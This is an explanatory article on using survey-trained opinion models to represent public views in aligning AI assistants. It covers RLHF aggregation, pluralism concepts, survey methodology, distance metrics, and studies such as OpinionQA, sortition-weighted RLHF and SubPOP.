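# Survey-trained opinion models as stand-ins for the public in aligning AI assistants

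## The problem of aligning an assistant with a divided public

A survey-trained opinion model is a language model that predicts how a group of people would divide over the answers to a question. Researchers build one by further training a general language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, on opinion survey results. Given a multiple-choice question and a description of a group, such as adults in the southern United States, the model estimates what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

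Survey-trained opinion models have drawn interest from people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. An assistant, meaning a language model that talks to users, has to reply when a user brings up a subject that divides the public, such as abortion, immigration or closing a street to cars. Developers cannot poll the public about every such reply, so some researchers want to use an opinion model's predictions in place of real people's judgments.

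### Training on human comparisons

An assistant begins as a general language model. Developers first train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies that people have written. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities like tact or safety there is often no single right reply to write down. People find it much easier to pick the better of two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the next stage, in which raters make these choices and developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. The assistant then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

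A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the raters' choices to the scores. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 1.39 points wins 80%.

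The formula has no term for the rater, so it assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all raters share the same underlying preferences. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters pick reply A and 20 pick reply B. Every rater might lean towards A and pick B by mistake one time in five, or 80 raters might firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B. Training gives A the same lead of 1.39 in both cases, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. The first explanation is reasonable for a question about arithmetic but usually wrong for a political one.

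*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats reward learning as a hidden voting rule that combines the preferences of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this rule is the Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to another reply from the pool.

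Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical city that is arguing over whether to expand its car-free streets. In it, 50% of residents want to expand broadly, 30% want to expand with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Assume also that exemptions are the second choice of everyone in the first and last groups, and that the middle group splits evenly between the other two options. Broad expansion then ties with exemptions at 50% and beats current access 65% to 35%, for an average, or Borda count, of 57.5%. Exemptions tie with broad expansion and beat current access 80% to 20%, for a count of 65%. The reward model therefore gives its highest score to exemptions, the first choice of only 30% of residents. That might be a decent result for a council that has to pick one policy, but it is a poor picture of what residents think.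 Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and say so when the company asks for feedback. The assistant learns not to mention it, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives the minority of information about how to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not contain enough information to determine which reply does the most good on average, so a better algorithm would not fix this in general.

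The last stage of training makes the imbalance much larger. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that when a share p of raters prefers one of two replies, a fully optimized assistant gives that reply with a probability proportional to p^(1/β) times the reply's probability before this stage. Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behavior, and developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, if both replies started out equally likely, an 80–20 split becomes 0.8¹⁰ against 0.2¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the assistant gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it still shifts the assistant toward the majority's reply.

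Some of this sharpening is useful. Raters in one widely used dataset disagree with each other 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error, which siding with the majority filters out. Slocum and colleagues devised a training method that can in theory reproduce the 80–20 split exactly, but found that it worked best at a setting between exact reproduction and standard training. Many developers instead reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote before training. But siding with the majority removes minority opinions in the same way it removes errors, and developers cannot tell from the comparisons which they are removing. This would be true even if the raters were a perfect cross-section of the public.

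### Three things pluralism could mean

Pluralistic alignment tries to treat disagreement as part of the target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three of its meanings: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The car-free streets example shows how much they differ.

Under Overton pluralism, one reply covers the range of reasonable views. A resident who asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets gets the case for broad expansion, the case for exemptions and the case for leaving things alone. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and including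 too many produces false balance. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both the share of people's views that appear in the reply and the share of the reply's views that people hold. A reply that offers broad expansion, exemptions and a total ban on private cars, which no resident wants, scores two thirds on both measures.

Steerable pluralism means that an assistant can take on a perspective when asked. If a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, the whole answer should follow from that priority. The perspective can also be that of a group of people. An assistant asked to speak for pensioners can change its answer a great deal and still be wrong about what pensioners think. Checking the answer's accuracy requires independent evidence about the group, because a changed answer shows only that the label had an effect.

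Distributional pluralism asks for the right frequencies. The model should favour broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and current access 20%. In symbols:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and g is the reference population, the people whose opinions the model should match. The vertical bar means "given". P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, and P_H is the share of humans in g who choose it. The shares for all possible answers form the response distribution. The formula uses "approximately equal" partly because no model is perfect and partly because P_H is estimated from a sample of people.

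The choice of g matters. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age band, and they show that a model's success with one is little evidence of success with the others. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts a 50–50 split overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

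Ordinary training seems to move models away from distributional pluralism, as the arithmetic above suggests. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues compared several language models with survey answers, before and after alignment training. For a version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions, and it also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The models tested are now several generations old.

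Taken literally, though, distributional pluralism is an odd goal for an assistant. If a thousand residents asked about the streets, the assistant would tell about 500 of them, chosen at random, that the city should expand broadly and another 200 that it should leave things as they are. It would also express harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues accept both points and think distributional pluralism is mainly useful for models that simulate a population or speak for one.

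An opinion model estimates how views are distributed in a population, and a developer may need that estimate even if the assistant's answers aren't meant to match the distribution. If the assistant is meant to cover the views people hold, the developer has to know which views those are. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the Overton window by polling, with a minimum level of support for a view to count. If the assistant is meant to speak faithfully for pensioners, it needs to know how pensioners divide.

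### Where the human side of the equation comes from

Researchers usually estimate P_H from representative surveys, such as those of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes an August 2026 wave with 5,166 participants.

The panel is a probability sample, which means people have a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew draws random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household, and selects the adult with the next birthday. People cannot volunteer to join, as they can for many online polls.

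Most of the questions that matter here are closed, meaning respondents choose from a fixed set of options. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* describes open-ended questions as ones people answer in their own words. Closed answers are easy to count, and the counts directly give a response distribution. But according to Pew, the pollster's choice of options and their wording, number and order can all influence how people respond.

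Some groups are harder to reach, so pollsters use survey weights, which count some respondents more and others less. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of those respondents counts roughly double. Pew starts from each person's chance of recruitment, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the country on age, gender, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and several other traits.

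The results depend heavily on those weights, because the cumulative response rate for the August wave was only 3%. That rate is the product of four figures: 12% of people responded to the original recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited then agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 92% of the panelists Pew contacted for the wave answered. Weighting can correct for the traits on the list, but if people who join panels differ from everyone else in some way the list does not capture, that difference stays in the data.

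Surveys also have sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from questioning some people instead of everyone. Pew gives a margin of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample. Pollsters normally calculate the margin so that the true figure should lie within it in about 95 surveys out of 100. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the margin is about 98/√n points. With 5,166 people that is 1.4 points, and weighting raises it slightly. Pew's margin is 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, and it would be larger still for narrower groups, such as young rural women.

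These margins cover less than people tend to assume. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) stresses that they apply only to probability samples, and that nobody can quantify a poll's total error, since badly designed questions and poor interviewing also add errors. Opinion models' predictions would be most valuable for small groups that surveys measure badly, but researchers have the least reliable figures for checking predictions about those groups.

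### How far apart are two distributions?

To say that a model's answers are close to the public's, one needs a measure of distance. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to agree. To calculate it, take the gap between the two shares for each answer, ignore the signs, add the gaps up and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far probability has to move between answers. With the options numbered in order (1 for broad expansion, 2 for exemptions, 3 for current access), it is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved when turning one distribution into the other.

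Suppose that among younger residents 70% want broad expansion, 20% want exemptions and 10% want to keep current access. Here are three models that try to predict this:

| | Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger residents | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
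| Model C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For Model A the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.1, because a tenth of the probability has to move one step, from exemptions to current access. Model C has the same total variation distance, but its missing tenth is at the opposite end of the scale, two steps away, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.2. This sensitivity to order is why Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, prefer Wasserstein distance to checking whether a model gets the most popular answer right. All three models here would pass that check. Wasserstein distance also depends on how the answer scale is numbered, which matters when comparing published figures. Numbering the scale from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 3 would halve every Wasserstein distance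 in the table.

Neither measure separates Model A from Model B. Model B gets the proportions slightly wrong. Model A, which is Wu and Bodhwani's own example, predicts that no younger residents want to keep current access, when one in ten do. In a group of 252 people, 10% is about 25 respondents, and the margin of error around a share that small is only four or five points, so sampling error can't explain a prediction of zero. A gap between 70% and 65% in the same group could easily be chance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting how a model treats uncommon answers alongside the overall distance, which is sensible because standard training already tends to underrepresent minority opinions.

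### The proposal

The proposal is to train a language model on representative surveys until its predicted response distributions come close to the real ones, then use it to predict the public's answers to questions no pollster has asked. Sorensen and colleagues suggested training on survey data in 2024 but doubted how well it would generalize to new questions, and Suh and colleagues have since built such a model for groups within the US population. The doubt about new questions is central because, where a good survey already exists, a developer can look up the result instead of predicting it. A developer could use the model's predictions to evaluate an assistant, to train one, or to inform its reply when a user asks a question.

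## What representative data adds, and what it cannot confer

Pollsters work hard to question a cross-section of the public, but AI developers mostly don't, because they recruit raters to judge replies quickly and consistently. The case for training an opinion model on surveys starts from this difference.

### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 19 of the contractors who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. OpenAI had screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers about which replies were better, with a minimum of roughly 75%. It also stated that it could not legally hire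 contractors by demographic criteria, which would rule out filling quotas for age or religion.

Raters for other early projects were no more representative of the public. *WebGPT* (2021), about an OpenAI model that looked up answers on the web, reports using 56 contractors, five of whom supplied around half the data. All the raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, lived in the United Kingdom. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that 81% of them were White and about 3% were 65 or older.

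None of this made the raters bad at the job. Only about 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. A rater's age and religion have little to do with whether a summary is accurate. They matter for the small share of questions that divide the public, which are the questions an opinion model is meant to answer.

Less is known about today's raters. Chalkidis (2025, *Decoding Alignment*) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found little about how companies select raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Companies also increasingly have a language model compare the replies, following written principles. This reduces the need for raters, but someone still has to choose the principles, and Chalkidis found that the documents often don't make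 clear who did.

On contested questions, a good survey is better than a pool of contractors in nearly every respect. Pew selects respondents at random, not because they applied for a job or agreed with the researchers. It records their age, religion, income and party, so anyone can see how groups differ. Experts choose the topics and try to word the questions clearly. Pew also publishes its methods and margins of error, so outsiders can check the target a developer claims to be aiming at, which they cannot do when the contractor pool is undisclosed.

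### What OpinionQA found

In 2023 researchers used surveys to measure how far language models were from the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers of 60 US groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the weighted answers of real respondents, using a score based on Wasserstein distance:

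score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the distance and N is the number of answers, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 1. Model C in the car-free streets table has a distance of 0.2 on a three-point scale, so it would score 0.9. Santurkar and colleagues averaged this score over all the questions.

All 60 groups resembled the population as a whole more than any model did. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

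The result that drew the most attention was about training on human feedback. The table compares davinci, an early OpenAI model without such training, with text-davinci-003, a later model that had it.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

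The later model, text-davinci-003, was further from all four groups, including the very liberal one, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no real group is that unanimous. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. It moved away less from liberals and high earners, but that doesn't show that the training made it liberal and well-off. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers, it matched liberals and moderates well, which means it reproduced those groups' majority views but left out their minority views.

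OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious, which partly fits what OpenAI had published about its raters. Santurkar and colleagues did not claim that the raters caused the shift, since OpenAI does not disclose who rates replies for its commercial products. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such shift. All nine models reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

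These models are long out of date, and newer results are mixed. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models, all from 2023, by having them score every possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions and converting the scores into shares. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched respondents overall, but the order of groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to Southerners with less formal education, almost the reverse of the 2023 finding. Telling the reward models which group to favour did not remove the bias. One reason for caution is that a reward model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly equal shares for every answer, and so will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

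The drop after feedback training isn't universal either. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chat version of a mid-sized Llama 2 model scored 84.3 out of 100 on the OpinionQA questions, against 83.0 for the version without chat training. The corresponding scores for a Llama 3 model were 79.9 and 77.8. Sorensen and colleagues had found that a version of Llama 2 moved away from US respondents, so the effect seems to depend on the model and on how researchers measure it. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant leans the way the 2023 models did, and has to measure the assistant's opinions against representative data.

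### Adding groups up to a population

Survey-trained opinion models make predictions for groups, and a developer will often want one figure for a whole population. That figure is a weighted average:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

As before, P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x. The weight w_g is the group's share of the reference population, and the weights add up to 1.

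Suppose that people under 35 make up 30% of a city's adults and 70% of them want to expand the car-free streets broadly. People aged 35 to 64 make up 45%, and half of them want this. People aged 65 and over make up 25%, and 26% of them do. The figure for the city is

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.50

If the age groups instead have roughly the weights they had among InstructGPT's raters, with three-quarters under 35 and nobody over 64, estimated support becomes 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65. This is 15 percentage points too high, even though every rater is typical of their age group.

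A developer can also change the weights to represent another population, such as a neighbouring city or the assistant's own users, without running a new survey. This assumes, for example, that people under 35 in the new population think like those in the old one.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that the formula works only if each person belongs to exactly one group. A developer cannot combine predictions for women with predictions for pensioners, because female pensioners would count twice. It needs separate predictions for women under 35, men under 35 and so on. Seven traits with four categories each give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, more than three times the number of people in Pew's August 2026 wave, so most combinations would contain no respondents. An opinion model can still make predictions for these empty combinations, which is an advantage over the raw survey, but the survey has no answers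 to check those predictions against.

Changing the weights can also expose errors that an accurate total had hidden. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' figures, the total is right only while the groups are equal in size:

| | Group A | Group B | Total, equal groups | Total, A is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Predicted support | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

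When the groups are the same size, the total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. In a city where Group A makes up three-quarters of the population, the errors only partly cancel, and the overall estimate is off by 30 points. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but smaller errors can cancel in the same way, so developers should check each group as well as the overall result.

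### Panels chosen by lot

A developer could keep using real raters and change how much each one counts, instead of predicting the public's opinions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lot (sortition) within quotas so that the assembly resembles the population. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' comparisons.

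They used PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' backgrounds, with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. Many different panels of that size met the quotas, so an algorithm gave each one a probability of selection. It set these probabilities to maximize the least likely rater's chance of a place, then the next least likely rater's, and so on.

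In the Hard Panel method, Sana and colleagues drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. In the Soft Panel method, they kept everyone but weighted each rater by π_i, the rater's probability of selection:

L = (1/145) Σ π_i L_i

L_i is the model's average error on rater i's comparisons, and training adjusts the model to make L small. Because each rater's errors are averaged first, someone who made hundreds of comparisons gets no extra influence. Sana and colleagues proved that the Soft Panel formula equals the average of the Hard Panel formula over all the panels the lottery could draw.

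The test used versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the different methods. They answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles for AI behavior, which about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. Another language model, GPT-5.2, ranked the answers. In 61.8% of comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters equally. The Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%, a small advantage but larger than the 1.4-point margin of error.

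The difference between 61.8% and 52.0% is strange for two methods that are the same on average. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one, or the small dataset may have helped for some other reason. Every model got the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model went through its comparisons about 20 times and the full-pool model only twice. When they reduced the number of steps, the gaps shrank but the order stayed the same. They did not compare the panel with 145 raters picked without quotas, which would have shown how much the quotas contributed. The Soft Panel result, which is modest, is probably the better guide to what demographic balance adds.

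### Opinions inferred from behavior

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built their training data from advertising records, without collecting ratings or survey answers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a library of ads with figures on the regions, ages and genders that saw each one. The researchers gathered about 1.5 million ads, adjusted the figures for the size of each group, and treated the groups that saw an ad unusually often as the most interested in it. From this they made ALPHA50M, a set of 50 million training exercises. In one kind, a model predicts which US state an ad would appeal to most. In another, it rewrites an ad that appeals to one age group to appeal to a different one.

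The assumption is that groups who behave alike also think alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked this by testing whether pairs of groups with more similar ad figures also gave more similar answers to Pew surveys. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. Squaring these figures shows that ad similarity accounts for about 76% of the variation in opinion similarity for regions and 42% for age and gender groups.

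Training on the ads raised the OpinionQA score of a 13-billion-parameter chat model from 84.3 to 89.4, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 88.8 to 90.0. It is surprising that ads help with questions about politics and religion. The gains were smaller on surveys from after the models' original training data ended, where the smaller model rose from 83.0 to 84.7 and the larger one from 84.9 to 85.2.

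The biggest weakness is that advertisers choose whom to target. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that targeting affects who sees an ad, but their adjustment corrects only for group size. If a company shows its truck ads mainly to men in Texas, the data record the company's guess about Texan men along with anything the men did. A model could learn marketers' stereotypes, which would be hard to detect as long as they were roughly right.

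Of these sources, surveys give the most direct evidence of what a population thinks about an issue. PRISM's raters judged actual replies, which is closer to what a developer needs for training, but PRISM has few raters, and most rating datasets don't record who the raters are. Ad data cover far more people, but none of them were answering a question.

### Who and what surveys leave out

Even the best surveys now miss most of the people they try to reach. Response rates for US telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, according to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026). Survey weights can correct for nonresponse only on the traits they cover.

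Suppose half of a city's residents trust institutions. Of those residents, 60% want a broad expansion of car-free streets, compared with 30% of the other half, so real support is 45%. If trusting residents are twice as likely to answer a pollster, they make up two-thirds of the sample, and the survey shows 50%. If trust is equally common at every age, income and level of education, weighting by those traits does not correct the error. An opinion model trained on this survey would learn the wrong figure, and a test against a second survey with the same flaw would appear to confirm it.

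Other people never had a chance of being selected. Pollsters draw their samples from a list, called a sampling frame, and a survey that recruits by post cannot reach someone who has no address. Pew's panel also leaves out people under 18 and people in other countries, many of whom use the same assistants as US adults. A developer cannot correct this by weighting, because a group with no respondents has no answers to weight.

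Whoever runs or pays for a survey also chooses its questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues assembled a larger version of OpinionQA with 14,554 questions on 104 topics, all from Pew. Researchers who train and test on such data inherit one organisation's view of which issues matter and which answers to offer. If nobody asks about exemptions for disabled drivers, the data will not show that some residents care about little else.

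Finally, demographic traits are only a rough guide to what people value. Sana and colleagues' panel matched US adults closely on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A married Protestant graduate in Manchester fills the same quotas as one in Memphis but may have very different views on gun ownership. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values". Surveying only US residents avoids this mismatch between countries, but people with identical traits still disagree. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using demographic labels to define and check a population, but not to assume that a group has one standard view.

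### Resembling the public and having its permission

Even if none of these problems existed and an opinion model predicted every group's answers perfectly, some critics would still object because the developer would not have consulted anyone.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, in fields from opinion polling to AI development. Fourteen mentioned speed as a reason, eight cost, and eight more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues accept that better technology might make the substitutes accurate. Their deeper objection draws on Sherry Arnstein, a writer on urban planning who argued in 1969 that real participation has to give people power. Participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist a project. If they see something unethical, they can go to a regulator or a journalist.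 A developer who replaces them with a model takes over some of those powers, and others disappear.

In the car-free streets example, a model might correctly predict that 20% of residents want to keep current access. If the city talked to those residents, some might object that the question ignored deliveries. Others might say they would accept the expansion if disabled parking stayed, or change their minds after hearing from a neighbour. Some might not want the city to use their views at all. The prediction includes none of this. For the same reason, few people would let a government replace a referendum with a forecast of the result, however accurate.

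Agnew and colleagues also argue that replacing people with language models makes the answers harder to interpret. A researcher understands what someone says partly by imagining being in their position, and it is doubtful whether anyone can do this with a language model. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that language models can complement human research participants but cannot replace them.

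These critics were mainly writing about general models used to simulate participants. A survey-trained opinion model has a somewhat stronger claim to represent people, because thousands of respondents knowingly gave pollsters their opinions on public questions. But they did not agree to let a company predict their views on other subjects and use the predictions to train a product, and they cannot see or correct those predictions. The people whose ad views went into ALPHA50M did not even answer questions.

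Sana and colleagues' panel also falls short, although it consists of real people. They drew its 145 members by lottery from an existing dataset, so, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, these people never met to discuss anything. Sana and colleagues say that democratic legitimacy takes more than demographic representativeness.

The best reply to this objection is that present raters have no mandate either. OpenAI, not the public, chose the contractors who trained InstructGPT, partly because they agreed with its researchers. Chalkidis found that developers generally set the objectives themselves, with little reflection on who ought to. Contractors can quit or complain, but those rights cover only their own jobs and give nobody else a say. So if a developer replaces contractors' judgments on contested questions with predictions based on surveys, the public loses no power, because it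 had none, and it may get an assistant that reflects more people's views.

I find that reply convincing as a defence of opinion models against current practice, but it does not show that anyone has authorized them.

It also works less well where a developer would otherwise have asked people. The roughly 1,000 US adults behind the 75 principles submitted 1,127 statements of their own and cast 38,252 votes on them, so they helped choose the questions as well as the answers. If predictions cost little and look representative, companies may stop running exercises like that.

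Agnew and colleagues do not rule out substitutes altogether. They would have developers ask communities whether they want to give up their role, and involve participants in setting a project's goals. Participants would then stay on to monitor whether the substitute represents them and to seek changes if it doesn't. For an opinion model, this could mean paying a few hundred people from different groups to review a sample of the predictions about their own group, with the power to have bad ones withdrawn. That would cost more than running the model alone, but far less than polling the public on every question.

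## How an opinion model is trained on surveys, and how accurate it is

Suh and colleagues released their dataset, SubPOP (Subpopulation-level Public Opinion Prediction), along with their code. Their method is simple enough to explain with one survey question.

### From a survey question to a prediction

Each training example consists of a question with its possible answers, a description of a group, and the share of that group that chose each answer. One question asks how likely a woman is to lose out on a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. Respondents can say very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or very unlikely, or refuse to answer. The group might be people in the southern United States.

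A program turns the question and the group into text. The text gives the region, then the question, then the answers lettered A to E, and stops where the letter of the chosen answer would come next. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could follow. Suh and colleagues treat the probabilities of the five letters as the predicted shares, so a single pass over the text predicts how the whole group divides without simulating individual southerners.

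Training compares the prediction with the survey. The measure of error, or loss, is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = Σ P_H(y | x, g) × ln[P_H(y | x, g) / P_M(y | x, g)]

P_H and P_M are the real and predicted shares, as before, and ln is the natural logarithm. The shares in this example are invented and leave out refusals:

| | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Very unlikely |
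|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Predicted share | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the loss | −0.208 | 0.277 | 0.139 | 0 |

For "somewhat likely", the contribution is 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.277. The contributions from all the answers add up to a loss of 0.208. A single contribution can be negative, but the total is never below zero, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

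The learning algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss. It pushes each answer's score up or down in proportion to the gap between the predicted and real shares. In this example, the gap is 0.30 for "very likely", which is pushed down, and 0.20 and 0.10 for the two middle answers, which are pushed up. After many steps on many questions, the prediction might be 0.35, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.09, which has a loss of about 0.006.

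This loss heavily penalizes a model for ruling out an answer that real people give. Models A and B in the car-free streets table score the same on total variation and on Wasserstein distance, although Model A predicted no support for current access. The KL loss is 0.027 for Model B and infinite for Model A.

Suh and colleagues also tried training on only the most popular answer to each question, which worked much worse because it left out how the group's answers were split. Using Wasserstein distance as the loss gave similar accuracy to using KL divergence.

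The opinion models were built from language models that had not been trained on human feedback. A chat version of Llama 2 put most of its probability on a single answer letter, such as A. Training on SubPOP spread that probability across more of the answers, but the chat version remained clearly worse than the version without chat training on one of the two tests.

### The data and the tests

SubPOP's training set has 3,229 questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. Suh and colleagues paired these questions with 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion, which gives about 70,000 examples. Each group supplies the same number of examples, although in one wave Protestants made up 40.8% of respondents and Hindus 0.9%. This keeps the large groups from dominating the training, but the targets for small groups are noisy. In a wave of 5,000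 people, 0.9% is only 45 respondents, so the margin of error for an answer near 50% is about 15 points.

The first test used around 500 contentious OpinionQA questions from Pew polls that were not in the training set. The second used 133 questions from the General Social Survey. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs that survey independently of Pew. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the largest and smallest Llama models in the study, which have 70 billion (70B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters, or adjustable numbers.

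| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The first row is the score a model would get by guessing that every answer is equally popular. For the last row, Suh and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the real respondents and measured how far the samples' answers were from the full group's. This shows roughly how much distance chance alone produces.

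Without training, the small model was barely better than the uniform guess. Prompting the large model closed 27% of the gap between the uniform guess and the resampled respondents on OpinionQA, and training it closed 57%. The other two models tested, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.102 and 0.096 after training. The trained models also beat Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on different communities' writing. It scored 0.285, worse than the uniform guess. Even the best result is three times the distance that chance would produce.

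The 70B model was almost as accurate on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, as on OpinionQA's Pew questions. This is the most encouraging result, because a model could do well on OpinionQA by learning patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires.

Training improved accuracy for every group. For the 7B model, it closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the untrained model and the resampled respondents, with an average of 46.7%. It worked nearly as well for groups that were not in the training data, SubPOP. For example, SubPOP has no age groups, but training still closed an average of 44.7% of the gap for them.

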